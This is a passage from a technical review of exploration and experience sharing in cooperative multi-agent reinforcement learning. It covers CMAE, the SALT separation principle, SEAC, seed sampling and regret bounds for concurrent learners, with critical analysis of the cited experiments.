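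CMAE then takes a batch of states the team has already visited and sets the one with the rarest value for the chosen variable as a shared goal. The agents train a separate set of exploration policies to reach it, while their main policies learn from the task reward. During training, the agents draw actions from both sets of policies, and the share from the exploration policies falls to zero. Every so often, CMAE also adds combinations of the chosen variable and one other.

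CMAE gives variables that have never changed an infinite η, so it never chooses them on their own. This avoids wasting time on constants, but it also means that the agents must move the heavy box once by chance before CMAE can choose the box's position to explore.

CMAE solved Push-Box in all five runs and needed 2.26 million steps to reach an 80% success rate. Wang and colleagues' two influence-based methods needed 160 million and 307 million. The learning algorithms differ too much for the difference in steps to measure the benefit of choosing variables. Q-learning with shared visit counts is a better comparison, and it earned no reward within 3 million steps, as it had on Pass and SecretRoom. However, when Liu and colleagues added frequent rewards for moving the box towards the wall, ordinary Q-learning did slightly better than CMAE.

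The clearest evidence comes from a StarCraft battle between teams of three Marines, where agents are rewarded only for winning. CMAE won 47.7% of battles on average, though results varied widely between runs. When it explored the full state space instead of a few variables at a time, it won 9.4%. In a harder battle, where three units must scatter five enemies and defeat them one by one, CMAE and every competing method won no battles.

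All these experiments used combinations of at most three variables. If the payoff depends on every agent's action, CMAE has to move on to the full space, and the number of steps is again of order l².

### When a team task splits into single-agent tasks

Some tasks allow a much greater reduction. Suppose a fleet of delivery vehicles has to reach a set of addresses, one vehicle per address. If the vehicles do not get in each other's way, each only needs to learn how to drive to any address, and a coordinator can assign the addresses.

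Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) prove when this works in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agents must be interchangeable, and each agent's movement and running costs must depend only on its own situation and action. The final cost must be an optimal transport cost, which is the cost of the cheapest matching of the agents' final positions to the targets.

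Let j(s, z) be the lowest expected cost for one agent to get from position s to target z. The team's lowest expected cost J then satisfies

J ≤ min_σ (1/N) Σ_i j(s_i, z_σ(i)),

where σ assigns each agent to a different target. Suppose vehicle A needs 2 minutes to reach the east address and 3 to reach the west, while B needs 4 and 9. Sending A to its nearest address costs 11 minutes in total, while sending A west and B east costs 7. A standard algorithm finds the best assignment in a number of operations proportional to N³, so the coordinator does not have to compare all N! possibilities.

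The two sides are equal if movement is deterministic. With random delays, the team can sometimes do better than the right-hand side, because vehicles can swap addresses after one gets stuck. Pezzetti and colleagues prove that the gap is at most the sum over time steps of L × D, where L measures how strongly the remaining cost depends on an agent's position and D is the expected distance between two random outcomes of the same action.

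The SALT method learns one policy and one estimate of j from every agent's experience. At first, half the assignments are random, so that the policy also practises on harder pairs of starting points and targets. This share falls during training. During execution, a coordinator can recalculate the assignment at every step, but it then needs every agent's position throughout, which is more central information than CTDE normally allows. With a fixed assignment, it needs the positions only at the start.

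Pezzetti and colleagues trained SALT with 20 vehicles on a 2,087-intersection model of southern Manhattan, then tested it with 1 to 100 vehicles without retraining. It reduced median travel time by 15% to 21% compared with shortest-path routing. The reduction was already 14.8% with a single vehicle, so most of the improvement probably came from better routes around traffic lights and congestion, not from coordination.

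Good assignments can also limit what the agents explore. In a separate grid experiment, Pezzetti and colleagues trained SALT with teams of 5 or 20, keeping the total number of agent steps the same. A lone agent reached its target 74.5% of the time after training in a team of 5, but 59.6% after training in a team of 20. The larger team could usually find easy assignments, so the policy had less practice on hard ones.

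### Training with 2 to 128 agents

Pezzetti and colleagues compared SALT with MAPPO on teams of 2 to 128 agents. Agents had to reach targets on a square grid, and a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. Both methods used PPO to update their policies. Each team was allowed about 2 billion interactions, counting each agent's step separately.

SALT had a 99% success rate at every team size, where success means an agent reaching its target. MAPPO stayed below 70% with eight agents. Where both achieved the same success rate, SALT needed up to 480 times fewer interactions.

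The grid also grew with the team, to keep the number of squares per target roughly constant, and the episodes became longer.

| Agents | Grid | Steps per episode | Team episodes within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 × 20 | 40 | 6.2 million |
| 32 | 40 × 40 | 80 | 781,000 |
| 128 | 80 × 80 | 160 | 98,000 |

The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of team size. Larger teams had farther to travel, which made the task harder for SALT too. Counting each agent's steps separately also gave larger teams far fewer team episodes. SALT loses little from this, since every agent's path trains the same single-agent policy, but MAPPO has to learn how the agents should divide up the targets.

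Pezzetti and colleagues attribute MAPPO's failure to the exponential growth of the joint state and action spaces. But MAPPO does not store a value for each combination, and in their setup the input to its critic grows only linearly, from 49 numbers for eight agents to 769 for 128. A simpler explanation may be that SALT has an exact algorithm for dividing up the targets, while MAPPO has to learn to do so from rewards.

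In a related test with seven agents on an 11-by-30 grid, MAPPO's agents got fairly close to their targets. Without noise, they finished an average of 0.96 squares away under the best matching of agents to targets, compared with 0.03 for SALT. Independent PPO, which has only local critics, averaged 1.06. For this task, splitting the problem helped much more than centralising the critic.

### Treating a coupled task as separable

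Searching each agent's actions separately can miss a reward that depends on the combination of actions. Suppose two agents have ten actions each, and only one of the 100 combinations is rewarded. If they start from a random combination and change only one agent's action at a time, returning to the start after each change, they cover 19 combinations. If the rewarded combination is among the other 81, they receive no reward and could wrongly conclude that none of their actions matters.

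SALT would fail in a similar way on the switch-and-door task. A robot that trains alone finds the door shut whenever it leaves the switch, so it learns that the next room is unreachable. No assignment of robots to targets can correct this, because the cost estimates are wrong.

Pezzetti and colleagues bound the loss from using a separable model when agents affect one another only slightly, as in light congestion. If the interaction moves an agent's next position by at most ε and changes the running cost by at most δ, it adds at most 2(δ + Lε) per step to the earlier bound. A door that only a teammate can open makes this bound very large, because the remaining cost differs so much between its two sides. The result does not cover collisions or hard limits on capacity.

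Joint novelty is therefore the better choice when a small team needs a combination that nobody can specify in advance, as in the rover tests. CMAE suits tasks where a few variables determine the reward, even if the agents must cooperate to change them, as with the heavy box. SALT can handle much larger teams, but the designer must already know that the task is to send agents to separate targets.

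That knowledge can sometimes turn a coupled task into a separable one. If a door needs two robots, the designer can place two targets beside it and tell the robots to push once both have arrived. Each robot can then learn its route alone, because the designer has already solved the part that required joint exploration.

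## Sharing experience, maps and learned parameters

An agent can tell from a novelty score that a teammate has found something new, but not what it found or how to get there. Agents can also share their observations, complete records of their attempts, or their learned policies. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three with learning alone and found that each could help, but that extra observations sometimes slowed learning.

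### Hunters that share what they know

In Tan's experiments, hunters use Q-learning to catch randomly moving prey on a small grid. Each hunter sees only the squares within a fixed distance. Its state is the relative position of the nearest prey in view, or a default value if it sees none.

Tan first gave a hunter a scout that moved at random, could not catch prey and reported what it saw. The hunter used these reports only when it saw no prey itself. Hunters with a scout caught the prey in fewer steps, and the scout helped more when it could see farther. Tan then had two hunters scout for each other, with mixed results.

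| How far the hunters could see | During training, compared with independent hunters | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest range | Worse | Same |
| Middle range | Same | Better |
| Longest range | Better | Better |

Tan explains that a short-sighted hunter could not stay near the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The partner had more situations to learn about but got little useful experience of them.

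Two hunters that could each catch the prey alone also tried three ways of sharing what they had learned:

- They used and updated a single table of action values.
- They kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
- After a capture, the successful hunter sent its partner the whole episode, and the partner replayed it to update its own table.

All three methods sped up early learning, with no conclusive difference between them. Independent hunters eventually did just as well, so sharing did not lead to a better policy. Episodes from an expert hunter, which always took the shortest path, helped more. Hunters with different sight ranges can also exchange episodes, whereas averaging requires tables with the same entries. Averaging can also require a lot of communication, since each hunter sends its whole table to all N − 1 teammates at every exchange.

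The results were different when two hunters had to close in on the same prey. If there were two prey, independent hunters often chased different ones. Hunters that could see their partner's position learned more slowly at first but eventually caught prey in fewer steps. Those that also shared sightings learned slowest at first but eventually needed the fewest steps. The final ranking was the same with only one prey, so choosing the same target was not the only benefit of the extra information.

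The slow start comes from the larger number of states. If a hunter can see two squares in every direction, the nearest prey can be in any of 25 positions or out of sight, which makes 26 states. Adding one partner's position gives 26² = 676 states, and adding three partners' positions gives 26⁴ = 456,976.

Learning more about partners does not always lead to better final results. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) studied predators and prey that all learn and see the full state. Some predators learned values for their own actions and others for joint actions. Against prey that learned independently and moved at the same speed, the predators that learned values for only their own actions eventually made faster captures. The joint-action learners still averaged over what their partners might do, as Claus and Boutilier's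 did.

### Learning from a teammate's trajectories

Tan's hunters exchanged only successful episodes. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) let every agent learn from all its teammates' experience, including their failures. Each agent in their method, SEAC, has its own policy and local critic, and acts on its own observations after training. But because SEAC uses teammates' observations, actions and rewards during training, Schäfer (2024) classifies it as centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) in *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

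To update its policy π_i, agent i minimises the loss

−δ_i log π_i(a_i | o_i) − λ Σ_{k≠i} w_k δ_k log π_i(a_k | o_k),

where o_k and a_k are agent k's observation and action. The term δ_k measures how much better agent k's step turned out than agent i's critic expected:

δ_k = r_k + γV_i(o_k′) − V_i(o_k).

Here r_k is agent k's reward, o_k′ its next observation, γ the discount factor and V_i agent i's critic. Agent i calculates δ_i for its own step in the same way. Minimising the loss makes an action more likely if δ is positive, whichever agent took it. λ sets the weight given to teammates' experience, and with λ = 0 the method becomes ordinary independent learning. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1.

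The weight w_k is the probability that agent i would have taken the action, divided by the probability that agent k would:

w_k = π_i(a_k | o_k) / π_k(a_k | o_k).

The weight corrects for a mismatch: agent k chose the actions, but agent i's update needs the average over its own choices. Suppose that at a junction robot B turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, while robot A would turn left 40% of the time and right 60%. When A learns from B, each left turn gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each right turn a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If B passes the junction 100 times, its 80 left turns count as 40 and its 20 right turns as 60, which matches A's policy. The agents use the same weights when they train their critics on one another's steps.

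Large weights make learning noisy, because a few of B's steps then have a large effect on A. Christianos and colleagues recorded the weights in a warehouse task, and most were between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents had learned similar but not identical policies. The researchers attribute the differences to the networks' random starting values and to a term in the loss that encourages each agent to keep some randomness.

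### Fewer steps in sparse-reward tasks

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC on ten tasks in four environments, with five runs per method:

- In a warehouse, two or four robots earn a reward of 1 for each requested shelf they deliver. Each robot sees only the 3-by-3 square around it.
- In a foraging game, two or three agents collect food, some of which they can only pick up together.
- Three predators chase a prey, and at least two must be next to it to earn a reward.
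- Three StarCraft Marines fight three others, with a reward only for the final result.

The first two baselines were independent actor-critic learners and a single policy network that all agents shared and trained on everyone's data. The other three were the CTDE methods MADDPG, QMIX and ROMA, which learns roles for the agents. The table gives the average final score on six of the tasks.

| Task | Independent | One shared network | SEAC | Best of the CTDE methods |
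|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 2.04 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, largest grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 2 agents, all food needs both | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, smaller | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, larger | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Independent learners never learned to catch the prey and showed no sign of progress on the largest foraging grid. SEAC learned both tasks, although its foragers still left more than half the food. On tasks where independent learners succeeded, SEAC needed up to 70% fewer steps. It increased computing time by 0.4% to 3.9%, depending on the task.

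In the warehouse, SEAC's scores began to rise after roughly 1/N of the steps that independent learners needed, where N is the number of robots. This would be expected if each robot needs a certain amount of experience before it makes progress. If that amount is 8 million steps, an independent robot must collect all of it alone, while four robots that share everything need to collect only 2 million steps each. The warehouse teams had only two or four robots, so the result does not show whether the reduction continues in larger teams.

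The shared network also trained on every agent's experience and learned about as quickly as SEAC, but it stopped improving earlier, so more data cannot fully explain SEAC's advantage. Christianos and colleagues suggest that SEAC's agents did better because they could develop different policies while still improving at a similar rate. Independent learners often improved one at a time. In the warehouse, a robot that learned first could take all the requests and leave its teammates with few rewards to learn from. In the predator task, a predator that could reach the prey got no reward until another could reach it too.

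Sharing helps agents learn more from a rare success, but one of them has to succeed first. In StarCraft, agents trained with Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) learned to run away instead of winning, and none of the other methods solved the task either. On the two tasks where success always required at least two agents to work together, a method using centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) did about as well as SEAC.

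Later results suggest that sharing trajectories is not the only way to solve the warehouse tasks. In a benchmark by Schäfer, MAPPO with one network for all four robots scored 49.4 in the smaller warehouse and 27.0 in the larger one. The network received each robot's identity, so it could learn different behaviour for each. The comparison with SEAC is rough, because these robots had a common reward and each score is the highest five-run average reached during training.

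### Why the agents need similar roles

A teammate's experience is useful only if the same action would have worked for the agent that learns from it. Suppose robot B can lift a shelf that is too heavy for robot A. A would learn from B's trajectories to try lifting it too. The weight w_k would not prevent this, because it compares only how likely the two robots are to choose the action.

SEAC therefore requires symmetry. All agents must have the same sets of actions and observations, and if two agents swap places, each must get the rewards and next states that the other would have got. Schäfer notes that agents cannot check this from their own experience, so the designer has to. Symmetric agents can still take different roles at the same time, because the same policy can make an agent stay on the switch or go through the open door, depending on where it is.

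The original derivation also assumed that each agent's reward depends only on its own action, which is false in a coupled task. Schäfer removes this assumption by starting from a case where both agents follow the same policy. After the weighting, A learns from B's steps how to act alongside a copy of itself rather than alongside B. This matters little while the policies are similar, but it could mislead agents whose policies have become very different.

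Some recent methods try to share experience between dissimilar agents, particularly language models that train on one another's answers. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects for differences in both ability and policy. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) treats the denominator of the weight as the critical design choice, and limits the influence of answers that do not match the learner's policy.

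### Smaller gains for Q-learners

Christianos and colleagues also tried sharing experience between deep Q-learners, which train on random samples of past steps stored in a replay buffer. These agents need no importance weights, because Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose. Sharing raised the average score significantly in a foraging task. In a warehouse task, it made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average.

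One reason for the smaller gains may be that each Q-learner trained on the same number of samples as before, with its teammates' samples replacing some of its own, whereas a SEAC agent trains on its teammates' steps in addition to its own. Schäfer also suggests that Q-learning became less stable because the data came from several policies, and that it copes less well with teammates whose behaviour keeps changing.

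Q-learners can gain much more if they select what to share. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023), each agent sends only the steps whose outcome differed most from its value estimate, for example the top 10% of its last 1,500. In Pursuit, where several agents must surround a target, the team's reward after 800,000 steps was 455 with selective sharing and 181 without sharing. Sharing everything gave a slightly lower reward than sharing nothing, and sharing a small random selection gave no significant improvement. The best results came from sharing 1% to 10% of steps. SEAC needed about ten times as many steps to match that reward.

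*Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019) had found something similar with two deep Q-learners. Sharing randomly chosen experience did not help, but more focused selection halved the number of episodes the learners needed. The method of Gerstgrasser and colleagues still requires interchangeable agents, because it assumes that experience that surprises the sender will also be useful to the receiver.

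### Maps that record their age

Du and colleagues designed their knowledge-sharing method for agents that may have different goals. Each agent must reach a goal on a grid where obstacles can appear and disappear. The agent keeps a map that labels every square, for example as empty, obstacle or unknown, and records the time since the square was last visited.

A bonus based on visit counts would discourage the agent from checking whether a corridor it knows well is now blocked. Du and colleagues therefore base the bonus on age. They give each square the value

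u = e^(d/2),

where d increases by 0.01 per step since the last visit. The agent's bonus is the average of u over its map. It makes up 10% of the reward for a move, and the task reward makes up the other 90%.

This formula does not fit Du and colleagues' description, in which returning to a square visited long ago raises the bonus. It gives a newly visited square a value of 1 and a square last visited 100 steps ago a value of 1.65, so returning to the older square would lower the bonus. With a minus sign in the exponent, the older square would have a value of 0.61, and the agent would raise its bonus by returning to update its map.

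When agents come within observation range of each other, they go through three phases:

1. **Share:** The agents announce their goals. Those with the same goal are peers, and exchange map observations and network parameters. An agent with a different goal acts as an advisor. It plans the shortest route to the other agent's goal and sends the squares along it, but not its parameters, because it trained them for another goal.
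2. **Reason:** For each square, the agent keeps the most recent report. It then uses a peer's parameters only if their two maps, as they were before the exchange, overlap by at most 50%.
3. **Aggregate:** The agent replaces its parameters with 90% of their old values plus 10% of the average of the selected peers' values.

The overlap test is meant to pick out peers with new knowledge, but it can also favour peers whose maps are out of date. It divides the number of squares on which the two maps agree by the number of different square-and-label pairs across both maps. If an agent and its peer have mapped the same 40 squares and agree on all of them, the overlap is 100%. If the peer's map is out of date and differs on 14 of those squares, the overlap is 26/54, or 48%, which is low enough for the agent to accept the peer's parameters.

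Du and colleagues found that when agents average their parameters, poor performers could harm the others, and they recommend giving peers a small weight. In Tan's tables, each entry meant the same thing to both hunters, but two neural networks can represent similar policies with very different parameters, so their average may represent neither policy. Agents can avoid this by copying a teammate's whole policy, which researchers have tried in large populations.

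### What three agents gained from communicating

Du and colleagues tested the method with three agents on maps of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. Training lasted 100 episodes of up to 300 steps. Either all three agents had the same goal, or two had the same goal and the third had a different one. The table gives the average reward per step, with features added from left to right.

| Setting | Independent | With map and ages | With communication | With goal awareness |
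|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, small map, fixed obstacles | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.139 |
| One goal, small map, changing obstacles | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.168 | 0.191 |
| One goal, large map, fixed obstacles | 0.233 | 0.239 | 0.216 | 0.229 |
| One goal, large map, changing obstacles | 0.243 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.235 |
| Two goals, small map, fixed obstacles | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.144 |
| Two goals, small map, changing obstacles | 0.203 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.225 |
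| Two goals, large map, fixed obstacles | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.232 |
| Two goals, large map, changing obstacles | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.246 | 0.233 |

Du and colleagues conclude that goal-aware and time-aware sharing significantly improves performance, but these results give little support for this. The differences are mostly smaller than the reported spreads, which range from 0.03 to 0.07. On the large map, independent agents scored higher than both kinds of communicating agents in all four settings. In three of the eight settings, the full method did better than agents that had a map and ages but did not communicate, and in the other five it did worse.

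The score is also a poor measure of search. It was higher on the large map, even though agents reached their goals there in only a few episodes. It also seems to include the novelty bonus, which the independent agents did not receive. Du and colleagues report that on the large map with two goals and fixed obstacles, agents with the full method tended to reach their goals more often and in fewer steps, even though their average reward was lower.

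The experiments do not separate exploration from help with planning. In every version, the reward for a move depends on the length of the shortest path to the goal, so it guides even independent agents there. Advisors also supply planned routes. The clearest comparison uses the full method with one goal, because all the agents are then peers and none acts as an advisor. In these settings, exchanging observations and parameters barely changed the four scores, which differed by 0.007, −0.007, −0.010 and −0.001 from those of agents that had only maps and ages.

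### Irrelevant and stale information in larger teams

Du and colleagues expect sharing to become less efficient as teams grow. They did not vary team size, but simple examples show when irrelevant and outdated information would become a bigger problem.

Suppose agents work in pairs, each pair has its own goal, and every agent sends one report per round to all the others. Each agent then receives nine reports per round in a team of ten and 99 in a team of 100, but only one comes from its partner in either case. Announcing goals first lets agents skip most reports, but they still have to exchange and check the announcements. If all 100 agents had the same goal, far more of the reports could be useful, though many might repeat one another.

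Teammates' experience can also crowd out an agent's own. If ten interchangeable agents share every step, 90% of the new data in each replay buffer comes from teammates, and with 100 agents it is 99%. If each shares only a tenth of its steps, the figures are 47% and 91%, so a fraction that works well in a small team may be too high in a large one. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) found that language models reached higher rewards when they trained partly on one another's answers, but those that relied heavily on others' answers went through cycles of learning and forgetting. It attributes this partly to weaker models' answers holding back stronger models.

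Staleness depends less directly on team size. If each square on a map has a 1% chance of changing at every step, a reported square has a 90% chance of being unchanged after 10 steps and a 37% chance after 100, regardless of team size. A larger team can have fresher information because its members visit each square more often. If agents spread their visits evenly over 400 squares, three agents return to each square about every 133 steps, and twenty agents every 20 steps. Larger teams lose some of this advantage if reports have to pass through several agents.

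Changes in the agents themselves cause more trouble in larger teams. A trajectory records what worked with teammates' policies at the time, and in a larger team more of those policies may have changed since. SEAC limits this problem by using new experience immediately, whereas a replay buffer can keep experience long after the agents have learned to behave differently.

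## Pooling data across parallel learners: seed sampling and regret bounds

In concurrent reinforcement learning, each agent explores its own copy of the same environment and cannot affect the others. An action therefore has the same chance of success whoever takes it, so shared experience does not become out of date when teammates change their behaviour. Examples include a group of robots that each practise the same task, or a website where each agent serves one user.

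This is a form of parallel search, so results about it do not apply to doors that take two robots to open. But the setting is simple enough for researchers to derive how much agents save by pooling their data.

### Adaptivity, commitment and diversity

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents need three properties to explore efficiently together:

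- **Adaptivity:** Agents use new data as soon as any teammate collects it.
- **Commitment:** Agents keep to a plan long enough to learn something from it, which may take many steps.
- **Diversity:** Agents divide up what there is to learn.

Adaptivity and commitment can conflict, because an agent that keeps changing its plans may never finish one. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy show this by extending standard single-agent methods to teams. All agents share the same pooled data and therefore have the same posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments. The methods differ in how each agent turns the posterior into a single model to act on.

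| Method | The model an agent acts on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | A random draw from the posterior, which the agent keeps for the whole episode | Adaptivity |
| Thompson resampling | A new random draw at every step | Commitment |
| Concurrent UCRL | The most favourable model that is still plausible | Diversity |
| Seed sampling | A combination of the latest posterior and random numbers that the agent keeps | Nothing |

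### Why optimistic agents all choose the same chain

In the Parallel Chains example, agents start at a junction with ten chains, each five steps long. An agent can't switch chains after its first step, and it gets a reward only at the end. Their initial beliefs about the chains' rewards are normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance that rises from 101 for the first chain to 110 for the tenth.

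Concurrent UCRL is an optimistic method, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate. If the margin is two standard deviations, the tenth chain scores 20.98 and the ninth 20.88. The difference is tiny, but every agent does the same calculation with the same data, so they all choose the tenth chain. Teams of language-model agents can similarly waste effort by repeating the same branches of a search.

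Once some agents report back, the uncertainty about the tenth chain falls and the next agents choose the ninth, unless the reward was exceptionally high. Agents in this example act at random moments, once per unit of time on average, so by the time the first of 100 agents reaches the end of its chain, about 70 have typically already left the junction.

Diversity helps the later agents, because they can learn about several chains from their teammates instead of just one. It does not help the first agents to leave, since whichever chain they pick has an expected reward of 0, while the best of the ten is worth about 16 on average. In simulations, the optimistic team needed 100,000 agents to get regret per agent as low as the randomised teams achieved with 100. Thompson resampling did as well as seed sampling, but only because the agents could not leave a chain once they had entered it.

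### Why resampling makes agents turn back

The Bipolar Chain is a line of 100 positions, with the agents starting in the middle. One end gives a reward of 100 and the other gives −100, and the agents initially consider both arrangements equally likely. All other steps carry a small penalty. As soon as one agent reaches either end, the whole team learns which end is which. Each agent has 150 steps, so it can walk most of the way to the negative end and still have time to turn round and reach the positive one.

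With Thompson resampling, an agent draws a new model at every step, and the reward is equally likely to be on the left or the right in each one, so the agent wanders at random. A random walk from the middle takes 2,450 steps on average to reach an end, and only about one agent in 10,000 would get there within 150 steps. In the simulations, regret per agent did not improve even in very large teams.

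Under both seed sampling and concurrent UCRL, agents walked straight to an end. Regret per agent fell as the teams grew because, when the first agent arrived, more of the others had not yet started or had not gone far in the wrong direction. The concurrent UCRL agents, being optimistic, all went right, but this did no harm because agents could learn the answer at either end.

### How seed sampling works

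Seed sampling keeps an agent's random numbers fixed while the data change:

1. Before it starts, each agent draws a set of random numbers, called its seed, and keeps it throughout.
2. Before each action, it combines its seed with the latest posterior to produce a complete model of the environment.
3. It works out the best policy for this model and takes one action.
4. It adds the result to the shared data, which updates the posterior for everyone.

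In Parallel Chains, the agent's estimate for chain c is

μ_c + σ_c z_c,

where μ_c and σ_c are the current mean and standard deviation of the team's beliefs about the chain. The number z_c is part of the agent's seed and comes from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose that for the third chain, agent A has z = 1.2 and agent B has z = −0.5. A's initial estimate is 12.2 and B's is −5.1, so A is much more likely to try this chain. If a teammate then reports a reward of 4, the mean becomes 3.96 and the standard deviation falls from 10.1 to just under 1. The two estimates are now 5.2 and 3.5. A may well choose another chain as a result, but only because of the new data, not a new random draw. The agents also disagree much less, since they are less uncertain about the chain's reward.

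The method can handle unknown transition probabilities in a similar way. For each possible next state, the agent has a fixed list of random numbers. It adds up the first n numbers, where n is a starting count plus the number of times that state has followed the action. It then divides this sum by the total of the sums for all next states to get the state's probability. Each new observation adds one number to one sum, so the agent's model changes gradually.

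The agents need no coordinator to divide the work, but dividing it by chance takes more agents. If ten chains look about equally good, it takes 29 agents on average before at least one agent has tried each chain, whereas a coordinator could cover them all with ten. The agents also share all their observations, so they are not fully decentralised in the strict sense.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's hardest test used a random network of 100 points, where 10,000 agents looked for the ten-link path with the highest total reward. Concurrent UCRL, which lacks diversity, had 49.9% more total regret than seed sampling, while Thompson resampling, which lacks commitment, had 191% more.

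### Swinging up a pole

These examples are small, and the first two were built to expose particular weaknesses. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) therefore tests seed sampling on a control problem. A pole hangs from a cart, and each agent must swing it up and balance it by pushing the cart left or right. Each push carries a small penalty, and the agent gets a reward only while the pole is upright and steady.

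In the first version, the agents kept a table of situations and each took 1,000 actions over 20 seconds of simulated time. The researchers then computed a single policy from the team's pooled data and tested it. As the team grew, the reward rose quickly with seed sampling, but much more slowly or not at all with the three methods that each lack one property.

The second version also requires the cart to stay near the centre. This adds two variables, which makes a table too large, so the agents estimate values with neural networks. Here the seed provides fixed noise. Each agent adds its own random number to the reward in every shared observation, always using the same number for the same observation. Each agent also adds the output of a fixed, random network to its value estimates. Agents therefore draw different conclusions from the same data, but each one is consistent over time.

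As a baseline, 100 agents used standard deep Q-learning and acted at random 10% of the time. Each took 3,000 actions, but none ever received a reward. The seeded agents learned to balance the pole, and their average reward rose with the number of agents.

This is good evidence that seeding works with neural networks, but little evidence about diversity in particular, because the baseline agents also lacked commitment. Occasional random pushes rarely add up to a swing. A team of committed agents that all explored the same way would have been a better comparison. The experiment used at most 30 networks, so in a team of 100 about three agents shared each one. Dimakopoulou and colleagues found that sharing did not seem to make the results much worse, which suggests that a large team may not need a different seed for every agent.

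### Regret with and without messages

Neither of these papers proves how quickly regret falls as a team grows. Lidard, Madhushani and Leonard (2021), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Fully Decentralized Communication*, do this for agents that use Q-learning with a bonus for actions they have rarely tried. There are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and each agent takes T steps in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the team's total regret are:

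- **N separate learners:** N √(H⁴SAT)
- **N learners that receive all of one another's data:** √(N H⁴SAT)

The second bound is smaller by a factor of √N. With 100 agents, the bound on total regret is 10 times the bound for one learner, instead of 100 times.

The square root appears because the error in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so an agent with N times as much data has errors about √N times smaller. The second bound is also what a single learner would get if it ran for NT steps, so pooling lets a team learn in parallel about as efficiently as one agent could learn in sequence.

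Sharing data reduces learning time by more than it reduces regret. If every agent receives all the data, the bound on average regret per step is √(H⁴SA/(NT)), which depends on N and T only through the total number of steps, NT. A team of 100 can therefore reach a given average regret after each agent has taken a hundredth of the steps that a lone learner needs. This fits the finding that warehouse robots with shared experience began to improve after roughly 1/N of the usual steps. Lidard and colleagues state that the number of samples each agent needs falls only by a factor of √N, but dividing their regret bound by the number of episodes gives a factor of N.

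Proving that pooling helps requires a lower bound on the regret of separate learners, because they might do better than their upper bound. A lone learner's worst-case regret is at least of order √(H²SAT), so N separate learners have a total of at least order N√(H²SAT). In *Cooperative Online Learning in Stochastic and Adversarial MDPs*, Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2022) give an algorithm for learners that share data whose total regret, in the same notation, is of order √(N H²SAT). They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Pooling therefore reduces worst-case total regret by a factor of at least √N, again apart from logarithmic factors.

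Simulations also support it. *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that add random noise to the rewards in their shared data, much as seeded agents do, but draw new noise for each episode. The researchers tested teams of 1 to 50 agents in 500 random environments per team size and recorded the highest regret. Regret per agent fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so each agent in a team of 50 would have about a seventh of the regret of an agent learning alone.

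To save memory, the agents in these simulations kept only the data from the previous episode. The proven regret bound for this version grows in proportion to the number of episodes, whereas the bound for agents that keep all their data grows with the square root of that number. A larger team can partly make up for the lack of older data, but without that data there is no guarantee that the agents keep improving.

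### How the communication network matters

Lidard and colleagues let agents share data without every pair being directly connected. At each step, an agent sends its neighbours a message containing the step and episode numbers, its identity, its state and action, the next state and the reward. The neighbours pass the message on, and agents discard it once it has travelled γ links.

To find the saving, divide the team into as few groups as possible, so that any two agents in the same group are at most γ links apart. If this takes χ groups, the main term of the bound is

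√(χ N H⁴SAT).

The team gets the full saving of √N when all agents form one group. If no agents are linked, each is its own group, so χ = N and the bound is the same as for separate learners.

For example, if 100 agents stand in a line and messages travel up to nine links, every ten consecutive agents form a group. This makes ten groups, so the saving is a factor of √(100/10), or about 3.2, instead of 10. For the full saving, messages would have to travel 99 links. The theorem also requires that messages last no longer than an episode, so episodes would need at least 99 steps. If the same agents were all connected to one central agent, two links would be enough.

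Lidard and colleagues ran a simulation with four agents in a line, each of which had to reach a landmark from its own starting position. After training, they swapped the starting positions of the two agents at the ends. Both did better if messages had travelled the whole line, because each had received data about the other's starting area. This shows that relayed data can be useful, but four agents are too few to test how the saving grows with the number of agents.

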